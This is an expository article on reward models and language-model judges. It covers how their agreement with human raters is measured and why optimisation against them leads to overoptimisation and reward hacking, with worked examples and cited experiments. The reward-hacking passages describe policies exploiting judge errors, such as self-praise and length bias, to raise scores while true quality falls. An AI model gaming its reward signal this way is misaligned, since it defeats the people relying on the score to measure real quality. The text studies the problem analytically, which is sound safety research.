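# Learned judges and reward models as training signals: how agreement with human raters holds up under optimisation

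## Learned judges, reward models and what agreement with humans measures

A learned judge is a model that scores another model's outputs in place of a person. Language model developers use judges in evaluation, to grade a fixed set of answers that people don't have time to read, and in training, where the judge's score is the reward. Training adjusts the model, called the policy, to raise its score. Arithmetic and much of programming don't need a learned judge, because a program can compare the answer with a known one or run tests. Medical advice, summaries and research work can't be checked this way, and a training run needs far more scores than people could supply.

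Developers usually justify trusting a judge by having it and human raters score the same outputs, then reporting how closely the verdicts match. Training then shifts the outputs towards whatever the judge scores highly. The score that training maximises, known as the proxy reward, can keep rising after true quality has begun to fall, which the field calls overoptimisation. How much of the original agreement survives is an empirical question, and it now also applies to graders of research replications. These graders score an AI agent's attempt to reproduce a paper's result by carrying out its experiment.

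### Reward models

A reward model is a network that learns from human preferences to give an output a single number. Its raw material is comparisons: a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In the standard construction, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, engineers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a score r. They then fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts two scores into a probability of preference:

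P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0, the difference of 1.0 gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater picks A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. In both cases, the update adjusts the two scores to make the observed choice more probable. The procedure amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out.

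Only the difference between two scores affects the predicted preference. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, 0.73, as scores of 2 and 1, so a single score has no absolute meaning. Because raters compare answers to one prompt at a time, the data don't determine how scores on different prompts relate. Scores also reflect whatever influenced the raters' choices among the answers they saw. If longer answers won because they were more thorough, length itself may raise the score. No comparison directly constrains the score of an answer unlike any in the dataset.

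Preference datasets often contain fewer independent comparisons than their size suggests. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, raters ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and nine answers make 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and Lambert notes that shuffling them into the training data made the reward model overfit. The InstructGPT team instead kept all the pairs from one prompt together in a single averaged update.

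### Language-model judges and rubrics

A language-model judge is a general language model that developers prompt, or train further, to grade outputs. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the prompts by the type of verdict they are meant to produce: a score, a yes or no, a choice between two answers, or a selection from several options. It also cites evidence that such judges agree with people more when comparing two answers than when giving scores.

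Without a rubric, the instruction can be very short. One template in the survey consists of an article, two summaries and the question of which summary is better. The prompt for MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat models, is more detailed. It lists helpfulness, accuracy and depth among the factors to consider, and includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers. Order can still affect the verdict despite this instruction, so some developers run each judgement twice with the texts swapped and average the results.

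A rubric replaces the overall impression with a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one particular prompt, which the judge checks one by one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual way of turning the checks into one number. Criteria with positive weights describe things the answer should do, and criteria with negative weights describe faults:

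score = (weights of desired criteria met + absolute weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for naming the main side effect and −2 for advising the patient to stop treatment without seeing a doctor. An answer that gives the correct dose, omits the side effect and avoids the bad advice scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. A blank answer scores 0.2 because it also earns the 2 points for avoiding the bad advice.

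*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls the fixed sum explicit aggregation and distinguishes it from implicit aggregation, in which the judge receives all the criteria at once and returns a single overall score. With implicit aggregation, developers don't have to tune weights, but they can't see which criterion earned the reward. Some systems with explicit weights score each criterion by the judge's probability of answering "yes" instead of a hard yes or no, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can then contribute unequally. For example, if meeting one criterion typically raises the judge's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another with the same weight raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, the policy gains four times as much reward from meeting the first.

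### How selection and training use the score

The simplest use of a judge is best-of-n selection. The policy generates n outputs for a prompt, the judge scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy itself does not change. A larger n means stronger optimisation pressure, that is, stronger selection for a high proxy reward. Rejection sampling goes further and fine-tunes the policy on the selected outputs, which according to Lambert are typically chosen from 10 to 30 or more per prompt.

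Reinforcement learning changes the policy directly. In its common form it maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y an output that the policy π generates for it, r the judge's score and π₀ a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that starting point. It is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), which is zero when the two models are identical. An output that the policy has come to generate ten times as often as the starting model did contributes log 10, about 2.3. With the constant β at 0.1, that costs 0.23 of reward.

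The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of output on which people checked the judge. But it depends only on how far an output is from what the starting model would have written, so it penalises a truly better output as much as an equally distant one that exploits an error in the judge.

Many recent experiments with rubrics use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates a group of rollouts (complete attempts) for the same prompt and has the judge score each one. It subtracts the group's mean from every score and divides by the group's standard deviation, then makes the rollouts above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. The scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 become roughly +1.4, −0.7, +0.4 and −1.2. It therefore does no harm if the judge overscores every rollout in the group by the same amount, but overscoring a single rollout alters what the policy learns. When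 all the rollouts score nearly alike, the division magnifies small differences, including those caused by the judge's errors.

### Measures of agreement

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human verdict. For a reward model, it is usually the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Accuracy is simple to interpret but easy to inflate. Suppose raters pass 80 of 100 outputs and fail 20. Judge A passes everything, so its accuracy is 80%. Judge B passes some outputs that raters failed and fails some that they passed.

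| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters pass, judge passes | 80 | 65 |
| Raters pass, judge fails | 0 | 15 |
| Raters fail, judge passes | 20 | 5 |
| Raters fail, judge fails | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| F1 for "pass" | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It equals (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected if both parties kept their overall pass rates but gave verdicts at random. The raters pass 80% of outputs. Judge A passes all of them, so Po and Pe are both 0.80 and kappa is zero. Judge B also has a Po of 0.80 but passes only 70% of outputs, so Pe is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 and kappa is 0.18 / 0.38 = 0.47.

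F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the judge's passes that raters also passed, and recall, the share of the raters' passes that the judge also passed. The useless Judge A has a slightly higher F1 on the "pass" verdict alone, which is why many papers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 values for each possible verdict.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do / De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing ratings, and on a graded scale it can treat confusing 4 with 5 as a smaller disagreement than confusing 1 with 5. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of hypothesis refinement, used it partly because it works for more than two raters.

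Kendall's tau is the common measure of agreement between rankings. It subtracts the number of pairs that the judge and raters put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divides the result by the total number of pairs. If the raters rank four outputs W, X, Y, Z from best to worst and the judge ranks them X, W, Y, Z, they agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. A judge that ranks them W, X, Z, Y also has a tau of 0.67. But under best-of-4 selection, the first judge selects X, which the raters ranked second, while the other selects W, which they ranked best.

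Correlation is a weaker standard than agreement. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with human raters is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. They treat this as a failure, which it is for a judge that has to apply a pass mark. But a constant shift would hardly affect best-of-n or GRPO, so the right measure depends on what the score is for.

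### Human agreement as the yardstick

A judge's kappa of 0.71 is hard to interpret without knowing how much people grading the same outputs agree with each other, which varies by task. The conventional label for values from 0.61 to 0.80, "substantial", doesn't take this into account. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reports both kinds of agreement. Its judge matched individual annotators on 86.7% of labels, with a kappa of 0.71, while pairs of annotators matched each other on 88.9%, with a kappa of 0.76. Replacing an annotator with the judge would have reduced consistency only slightly. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judge of a proposed law's structure reached a weighted kappa of 0.84 with the consensus of five experts, whose agreement with each other ranged from 0.74 to 0.90.

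Agreement can also be poor. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small open models score 300 answers from a version of GPT-2, a very weak language model by current standards. The people's scores correlated at 0.967 on average, so the task left little room for reasonable disagreement. The model judges' scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and 0.340, although the judges gave exactly the same score on all three repetitions for 97.3% and 92.3% of answers. Results from such small models can't be used to predict how well the best current judges would do, and such close agreement among nine people on a 100-point scale is surprising enough to warrant a second sample. Still, the study shows that a judge can score consistently and agree poorly with people. Agreement also varies too much for any one figure to be typical. For medical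 uses alone, the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found kappas between judges and experts from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies.

Agreement between humans is a benchmark for judges but not quite an upper limit. Han and colleagues tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers and found an average kappa of 0.801 between human annotators, while the best judge reached 0.813. A judge can be closer to the middle of human opinion than one person is to another. They leave open whether such high consistency reflects better judgement or oversimplifies hard cases.

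Measured agreement also depends on which human labels the judge is compared with. *Tiny Moves* counts an error as present in its consensus label only when both annotators flagged it independently, so a judge that flags an error only one annotator noticed is marked wrong.

### Agreement before and after training

Each of these measures is an average over a particular set of outputs from a particular model. Mahmoud and colleagues chose their training judges by comparing candidates with a panel of three stronger models on answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the policy they were about to train. The panel provided the reference score, which is a score that researchers trust more than the proxy and keep out of training. On science prompts, GPT-4o-mini matched the panel on 75.8% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel refused on 19.8% of criteria and refused credit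 that the panel gave on 4.4%. Undeserved credit is the more dangerous error in a training signal, because the policy learns to produce more of whatever earns it.

Those percentages measure agreement on answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote before training. After several hundred updates, the policy writes different answers, selected for high scores from the same judge, so agreement must be measured again. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the panel's on 300 test prompts per field after every 25 training iterations. Whether the original figure still holds depends on three questions that a single agreement statistic tends to combine.

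Accuracy, kappa and similar metrics measure how well the judge matches people on average, for outputs like those in the test set. High agreement on these metrics is enough if the judge will only grade more outputs of the same kind.

Training and selection depend far more on whether the judge agrees with people about the outputs it scores highest than on its average agreement with them. Suppose a judge wrongly gives top marks to one output in every hundred and scores the rest correctly. Its accuracy is 99%, but a best-of-100 draw contains at least one of those bad outputs 63% of the time, and the judge ranks it at or near the top. Average accuracy over the whole test set therefore barely reflects a fault that decides most selections.

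Raters can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a mistake. Physicians who grade a fluent answer without looking up the dose may all pass the same wrong dose, and a judge trained on their ratings will pass it too, while its agreement with them, measured by kappa, remains high. More ratings of the same kind cannot uncover such an error, so someone has to look up the dose, run the code or repeat the experiment.

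## Why selecting outputs by score lowers agreement

A judge's agreement with people can fall during training even though the judge stays the same, because training changes the outputs it scores. A few invented numbers illustrate how large this effect can be, and why quality sometimes rises as agreement falls and sometimes collapses with it. An output counts as "good" in these calculations if it passes a careful check, so they leave aside the mistakes that raters share.

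### A pass/fail judge

Suppose that 200 of a policy's 1,000 outputs are good. The judge passes 90% of the good ones (180) and 5% of the bad ones (40). It is right about 180 good outputs and 760 bad ones, which gives 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.82.

Training then makes the policy produce only outputs that the judge passes, in the same proportions as before. Of every 220 such outputs, 180 are good, so quality has risen from 20% to 82%. The judge now passes everything, so its only errors are the 18% of outputs that are bad. Agreement has fallen by twelve points to 82%, and kappa has fallen to zero. This is because most of the judge's correct verdicts used to be rejections of bad outputs, and the policy no longer produces outputs that the judge rejects.

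A drop in agreement therefore does not prove that training did harm, and the original 94% agreement does not determine how well training will go. A stricter judge that passes 70% of good outputs and no bad ones also agrees with the truth on 94% of outputs, and a policy trained to produce only outputs it passes will produce only good ones. A laxer judge that passes every good output and 7.5% of bad ones has the same 94% agreement, but only 77% of the outputs it passes are good. The difficulty of the task matters even more. If only 2% of outputs are good before training, the original judge's agreement is 95%, but only 27% of the outputs it passes are good.

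Once every output passes, the score no longer separates good outputs from bad ones, and training can't raise it further. Quality stops at 82%, but this reward doesn't lower it. It would do so only if the judge scored some bad outputs above good ones.

### A graded judge with one rare error

Suppose the judge now gives scores between 0 and 1. 20% of outputs are good and score 0.8. Another 0.1% are of a flawed kind, perhaps answers that announce their own correctness, and score 1.0. Everything else scores 0. Across the untrained policy's outputs, the correlation between the score and whether the output is good is 0.995, and a test set of 300 outputs has a 74% chance of containing none of the flawed kind.

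For the KL-penalised objective, the ideal result of training has an exact formula. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the objective, which requires r − β · log(π/π₀) to be the same for every output. It follows that

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, describe this as an idealised form of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the weight of good outputs by exp(8), about 2,981, and that of flawed outputs by exp(10), about 22,026. The weights become 596 for good outputs, 22 for flawed ones and 0.8 for the rest, so the flawed kind makes up about 4% of outputs. With β at 0.02, its weight is 110 times that of the good outputs and its share is 99%.

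| β | Good outputs | Flawed outputs | Mean score | Correlation of score with truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.1% | 0.16 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.4% | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 92% | 1.3% | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 3.6% | 0.81 | −0.66 |
| 0.05 | 79% | 21% | 0.84 | −1.00 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 99% | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The mean score rises all the way down the table, while quality rises to 96% and then collapses. The correlation is already negative at β = 0.1, where quality peaks, because the outputs that scored 0 have almost disappeared and most of the remaining variation is between good outputs at 0.8 and flawed ones at 1.0. A developer who measured agreement again at that point would see a warning sign that is absent from both the mean score and the average quality.

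Being rare does little to stop a flaw from becoming common under selection. The ratio of flawed to good outputs is (0.001/0.2) · exp(0.2/β), which reaches one at β = 0.038. If the flaw were ten times rarer, the ratio would still reach one at β = 0.026.

The formula assumes that training finds the optimum, but a real policy learns only from the outputs it generates. With 16 rollouts per prompt, a flaw in one output per thousand turns up about once in 60 prompts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested something close to this example. They added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an output showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the total. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. They hypothesise that in the other two,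 the rewarded behaviour was too rare for the policy to discover in the training steps available. If so, rarity delays exploitation, but a policy could still discover the behaviour in a longer run.

### Bell-curve error and heavy-tailed error

Errors can also affect every output a little. In the simplest model, the score is the sum of true quality and error, which are independent and normally distributed. If score and quality have a correlation of 0.8, the error's standard deviation is 0.75 times that of quality. The highest-scoring of n outputs then has an expected quality, in standard deviations above the mean, of 0.8 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. That maximum is 1.77 for n = 16 and 3.24 for n = 1,000, so selection improves expected quality by about 1.4 and 2.6 standard deviations respectively.

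As n grows, the score overstates the winner's true quality by more, from 0.8 standard deviations at n = 16 to 1.5 at n = 1,000. Agreement also falls. Among the winners from many prompts, the correlation between score and quality drops from about 0.59 at n = 16 to about 0.42 at n = 1,000. Still, a larger n always gives better outputs on average.

There is some evidence that real reward optimisation resembles this model. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best reference score that selection could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as their Gaussian theory predicts, and the fit had an R² of 0.95 to 0.99. But because the reference was itself a model, the experiment gives little evidence of how far either it or the smaller models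 would depart from human raters.

The effect of selection depends heavily on the shape of the error's distribution, especially its tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A heavy tail thins out more slowly than any exponential curve, so enormous errors occasionally occur. For example, a second judge might score 999 of every 1,000 outputs perfectly and add a huge bonus of widely varying size to the other one, whatever its quality. This judge orders 99.9% of random pairs correctly, compared with 80% for the judge with Gaussian error. The table gives the expected quality of the highest-scoring output, in standard deviations above the average output.

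| n | Gaussian error, correlation 0.8 | Rare, huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

A set of 5,000 candidates almost certainly includes some outputs whose scores contain a bonus unrelated to quality. Selecting by score picks the output with the largest bonus, even though that output is no better than one picked at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between score and goal among the top-scoring options. If the error in the score is normally distributed, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly as selection tightens. If the error is exponentially distributed and the goal lies between 0 and 1, the correlation reaches exactly zero, after which further selection neither helps nor harms. If the error follows a power law and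 has a heavier tail than the goal, the correlation turns negative. By their rough thresholds, a score with an overall correlation of 0.99 stays informative under normal error until selection keeps fewer than about one option in 50 billion. Under power-law error, they advise against keeping fewer than the top 14%.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy-tailed error in the score can cancel the whole benefit of selection. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the outputs above it returns to its level without selection. The theorem assumes that error and quality are independent, quality has a finite average, and the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than quality's.

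Kwa and colleagues also prove a result about the KL penalty that doesn't require independence. If the untrained policy's scores have a heavy tail, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. For example, if an output scores above t with probability 1/t³, scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them once in a thousand outputs raises the average score by at least 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, producing scores above 1,000 at that rate would require a divergence of about 500. The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow.

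They also checked the tails of two open reward models. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 texts by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring strings found only very improbable ones. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and add about 0.02 to the reward. This is reassuring about those two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. A rubric score between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail, which rules out the catastrophic result but not a collapse in quality. Quality fell to 1% with the graded judge above, even though that judge never gave more than 1.0.

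The guarantee for thin tails is harder to rely on. If error and quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues say that independence "seems to be violated in practice", and they show how much depends on it. Let quality be standard normal, and let the judge score mediocre outputs, those within one standard deviation of the average, with an error whose standard deviation is 2. It scores all other outputs exactly. The error averages zero at every level of quality and its tail is thin. Yet above a score of 4, mediocre outputs outnumber excellent ones by more than 500 to 1, so quality stops improving however high the threshold goes. (The paper gives the limit as 0. Working the example through gives 1, the top of the mediocre band, which is still a hard stop.)

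Real judges almost certainly fail the independence condition, because they respond to features such as length and confident tone that are related to quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence explains why experiments find that true quality falls when outputs are optimised against reward models whose scores look light-tailed. They also allow that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out a version of the theory without the independence assumption.

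Selection and training also differ in which judge errors affect them. Wang and colleagues model a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias that depends on the output's content, and noise. If the noise is fresh each time the judge runs, it can change which output best-of-n selects, but a policy can't learn to produce it because it isn't tied to any particular kind of output. Because this noise averages out over many updates and bias doesn't, the judge's consistent errors are the ones that shape a trained policy.

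### Four variants of Goodhart's law

These calculations are examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms by which this happens and note that they often occur together.

The Gaussian example illustrates regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. This happens with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this variant as the easiest to deal with, because Bayes' rule gives a correction. In the Gaussian example, the correction is to multiply every score by 0.64, so a best-of-1,000 winner that scores 4.05 has an expected quality of 2.6. This removes the bias from the estimate but doesn't improve the selection, because multiplying every score by the same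 positive number leaves the same output on top.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to outputs unlike those on which anyone checked the measure. The judge may have learned a simplification that works only over the usual range. For example, if 300-word answers beat 100-word answers in the preference data, a reward model might keep increasing the reward with length up to 3,000 words. Or the true relationship may change, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of wind gauges that read too low above the speed they were built for. The rare flaw in the graded example is a case of extremal Goodhart, since it hardly appears in the untrained policy's outputs. *Embedded Agency* considers this variant harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. More human labels from the extreme region would help with extremal error but wouldn't remove regressional error.

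Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that has learned to reward length, so optimisation makes answers longer but no better. Manheim and Garrabrant also include direct manipulation of the measure in this category, such as a teacher changing grades.

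In the adversarial variant, an incentive leads another agent, with goals of its own, to change something that was constant when the regulator chose the measure. The best-known example is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Reinforcement learning has this structure, although it is debatable whether a policy counts as an agent with its own goals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial effects out of its results on the ground that its models, which date from 2022, weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that its curves might not hold for models that are.

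### Unhackable proxies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when an imperfect proxy for the true reward, such as a learned judge, is safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the proxy ranks some policy π′ above another policy π while the true reward ranks π above π′. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and increasing the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

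Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. Incorrect weights can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is still unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, that proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone. A rubric that omits criteria or rounds their weights is the same kind of proxy.

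The safe cases disappear once the policy can act at random. Under the earlier proxy, which rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads earns 0.5 on both. The proxy ranks the second robot higher, although the first is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The result still holds if only policies with nearly the best reward are considered. For a finite list of policies, there are always unhackable proxies that aren't equivalent to the true reward, but a particular judge may not be one of them.

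Language models sample their words at random and training adjusts the probabilities continuously, so the negative result applies to them. No learned judge in use ranks all possible policies correctly, so every one is hackable. But a judge counts as hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, including a pair that training would never reach. As Skalse and colleagues point out, hackability does not guarantee that hacking will happen. The definition also does not separate good judges from poor ones, because both are hackable.

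### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

The definition in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) does tell them apart. It starts from a base policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses both definitions, calls this one less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

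By this standard, the pass/fail example involves no reward hacking, because quality ends far above its starting point. The graded example involves it at β = 0.02, where only 1% of outputs are good, compared with 20% before training. At β = 0.05, the policy exploits the judge's error in a fifth of its outputs and quality is already past its peak, which would ordinarily be called reward hacking. The definition doesn't count it because 79% of outputs are good, still well above the initial 20%.

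Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. Like KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy has moved, but it grows much faster when the new policy favours outputs that were rare under the base policy. The bound comes from splitting the judge's score into a part that follows true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it, because χ² limits how much the policy can gain from the remainder.

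The bound needs no assumption about tails or independence, so it can be conservative. For the Gaussian judge with a correlation of 0.8, it guarantees an improvement of 0.44 standard deviations at best-of-4. At best-of-16 it guarantees only 0.19, although the actual gain is 1.4, and by best-of-32 it guarantees nothing. For the graded judge, the bound is nearly exact. As β falls from 0.1 to 0.02 with that judge, the KL divergence rises from 1.6 to 6.8, while χ² rises from about 5 to about 980. This difference is why Laidlaw and colleagues argue for penalising χ² instead of KL.

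The researchers tested the definition in five settings, and in each the correlation between the proxy and the true reward held under the base policy and broke down under optimisation. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed. The trained cars blocked the motorway entrances, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left everyone on the ramps waiting. In the language-model setting, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. Optimising the proxy without a penalty reduced the larger model's score from 16.37 to 9.16. The researchers found that enough optimisation could also exploit the larger model.

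A real judge can meet the condition on the base policy, and a standard agreement test comes close to checking it, provided the test outputs come from the policy that developers are about to train. Estimating r precisely enough is harder. In the theory, the strength of the penalty is proportional to √(1 − r²). The true r in the graded example is 0.995, but any test set with no flawed outputs gives an r of exactly 1, and so a recommended penalty of zero. With 300 test outputs, that would happen about three times in four.

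## How far true quality rises before it falls: experiments on reward models

The judges in those examples were invented, so they can't show where quality peaks for a real reward model. Finding the peak requires measuring true quality at many stages of optimisation, against many reward models, and each measurement takes many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided collecting so many ratings by using a second, larger reward model in place of people.

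### A reward model in place of people

The researchers took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, trained on human comparisons, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" reward model to score pairs of answers from the policy, and always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way, held back a tenth for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy, either by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, and scored the outputs with the gold model at every stage. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

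The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Two formulas described the gold score R well, both in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curves. Roughly, α is the rate at which optimisation improves true quality at first, and β is the strength of the effect that later reverses the gain. This β is not the penalty constant of the KL-penalised objective.

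For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to 60,000 and found that the formula still held, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they already had. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported. They picked it over several alternatives because it extrapolated better, and it can't be right for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

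### Where the two curves peak

The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd.

The paper plots the coefficients but does not list their values, so the table uses α = 1 and β = 0.2 as an illustration. The range of n is the same as in the experiment.

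| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 (peak) | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With best-of-n, drawing ten outputs gives 72% of the largest possible gain. Past the peak, the score falls by only 7% while n grows more than fortyfold, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n. This makes it hard to push best-of-n far past its peak by accident.

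Reinforcement learning is easier to overdo. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.48, where d is 7.4 and the KL divergence is 55. In the experiments without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Training for twice as long as it takes to reach the peak would lower the gold score to 0.91, and training for 2.7 times as long would cancel the whole gain. The peak's location is also very sensitive to the coefficients. If β were 0.15 instead of 0.2, the peak would move from a KL divergence of 55 to about 400, so a developer who estimates β slightly wrong could stop training much too early or much too late.

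KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimisation under reinforcement learning and best-of-n, so a divergence of 55 under the first isn't necessarily more optimisation than 6 under the second. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence for the same gain in gold score, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

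### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size and only β changed, falling as the proxy grew. Under the formula, a lower β makes the peak later and higher.

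The researchers link the coefficients to the variants of Goodhart's law. They use regressional error to explain why the gold score initially lags the proxy reward, and attribute its later fall, governed by β, mostly to extremal error. Independent Gaussian error alone, as in the earlier example, would not make the gold score fall.

More data also helped, but only above a threshold. Proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Repeating the same data made little difference. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes through the same 2,000 lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

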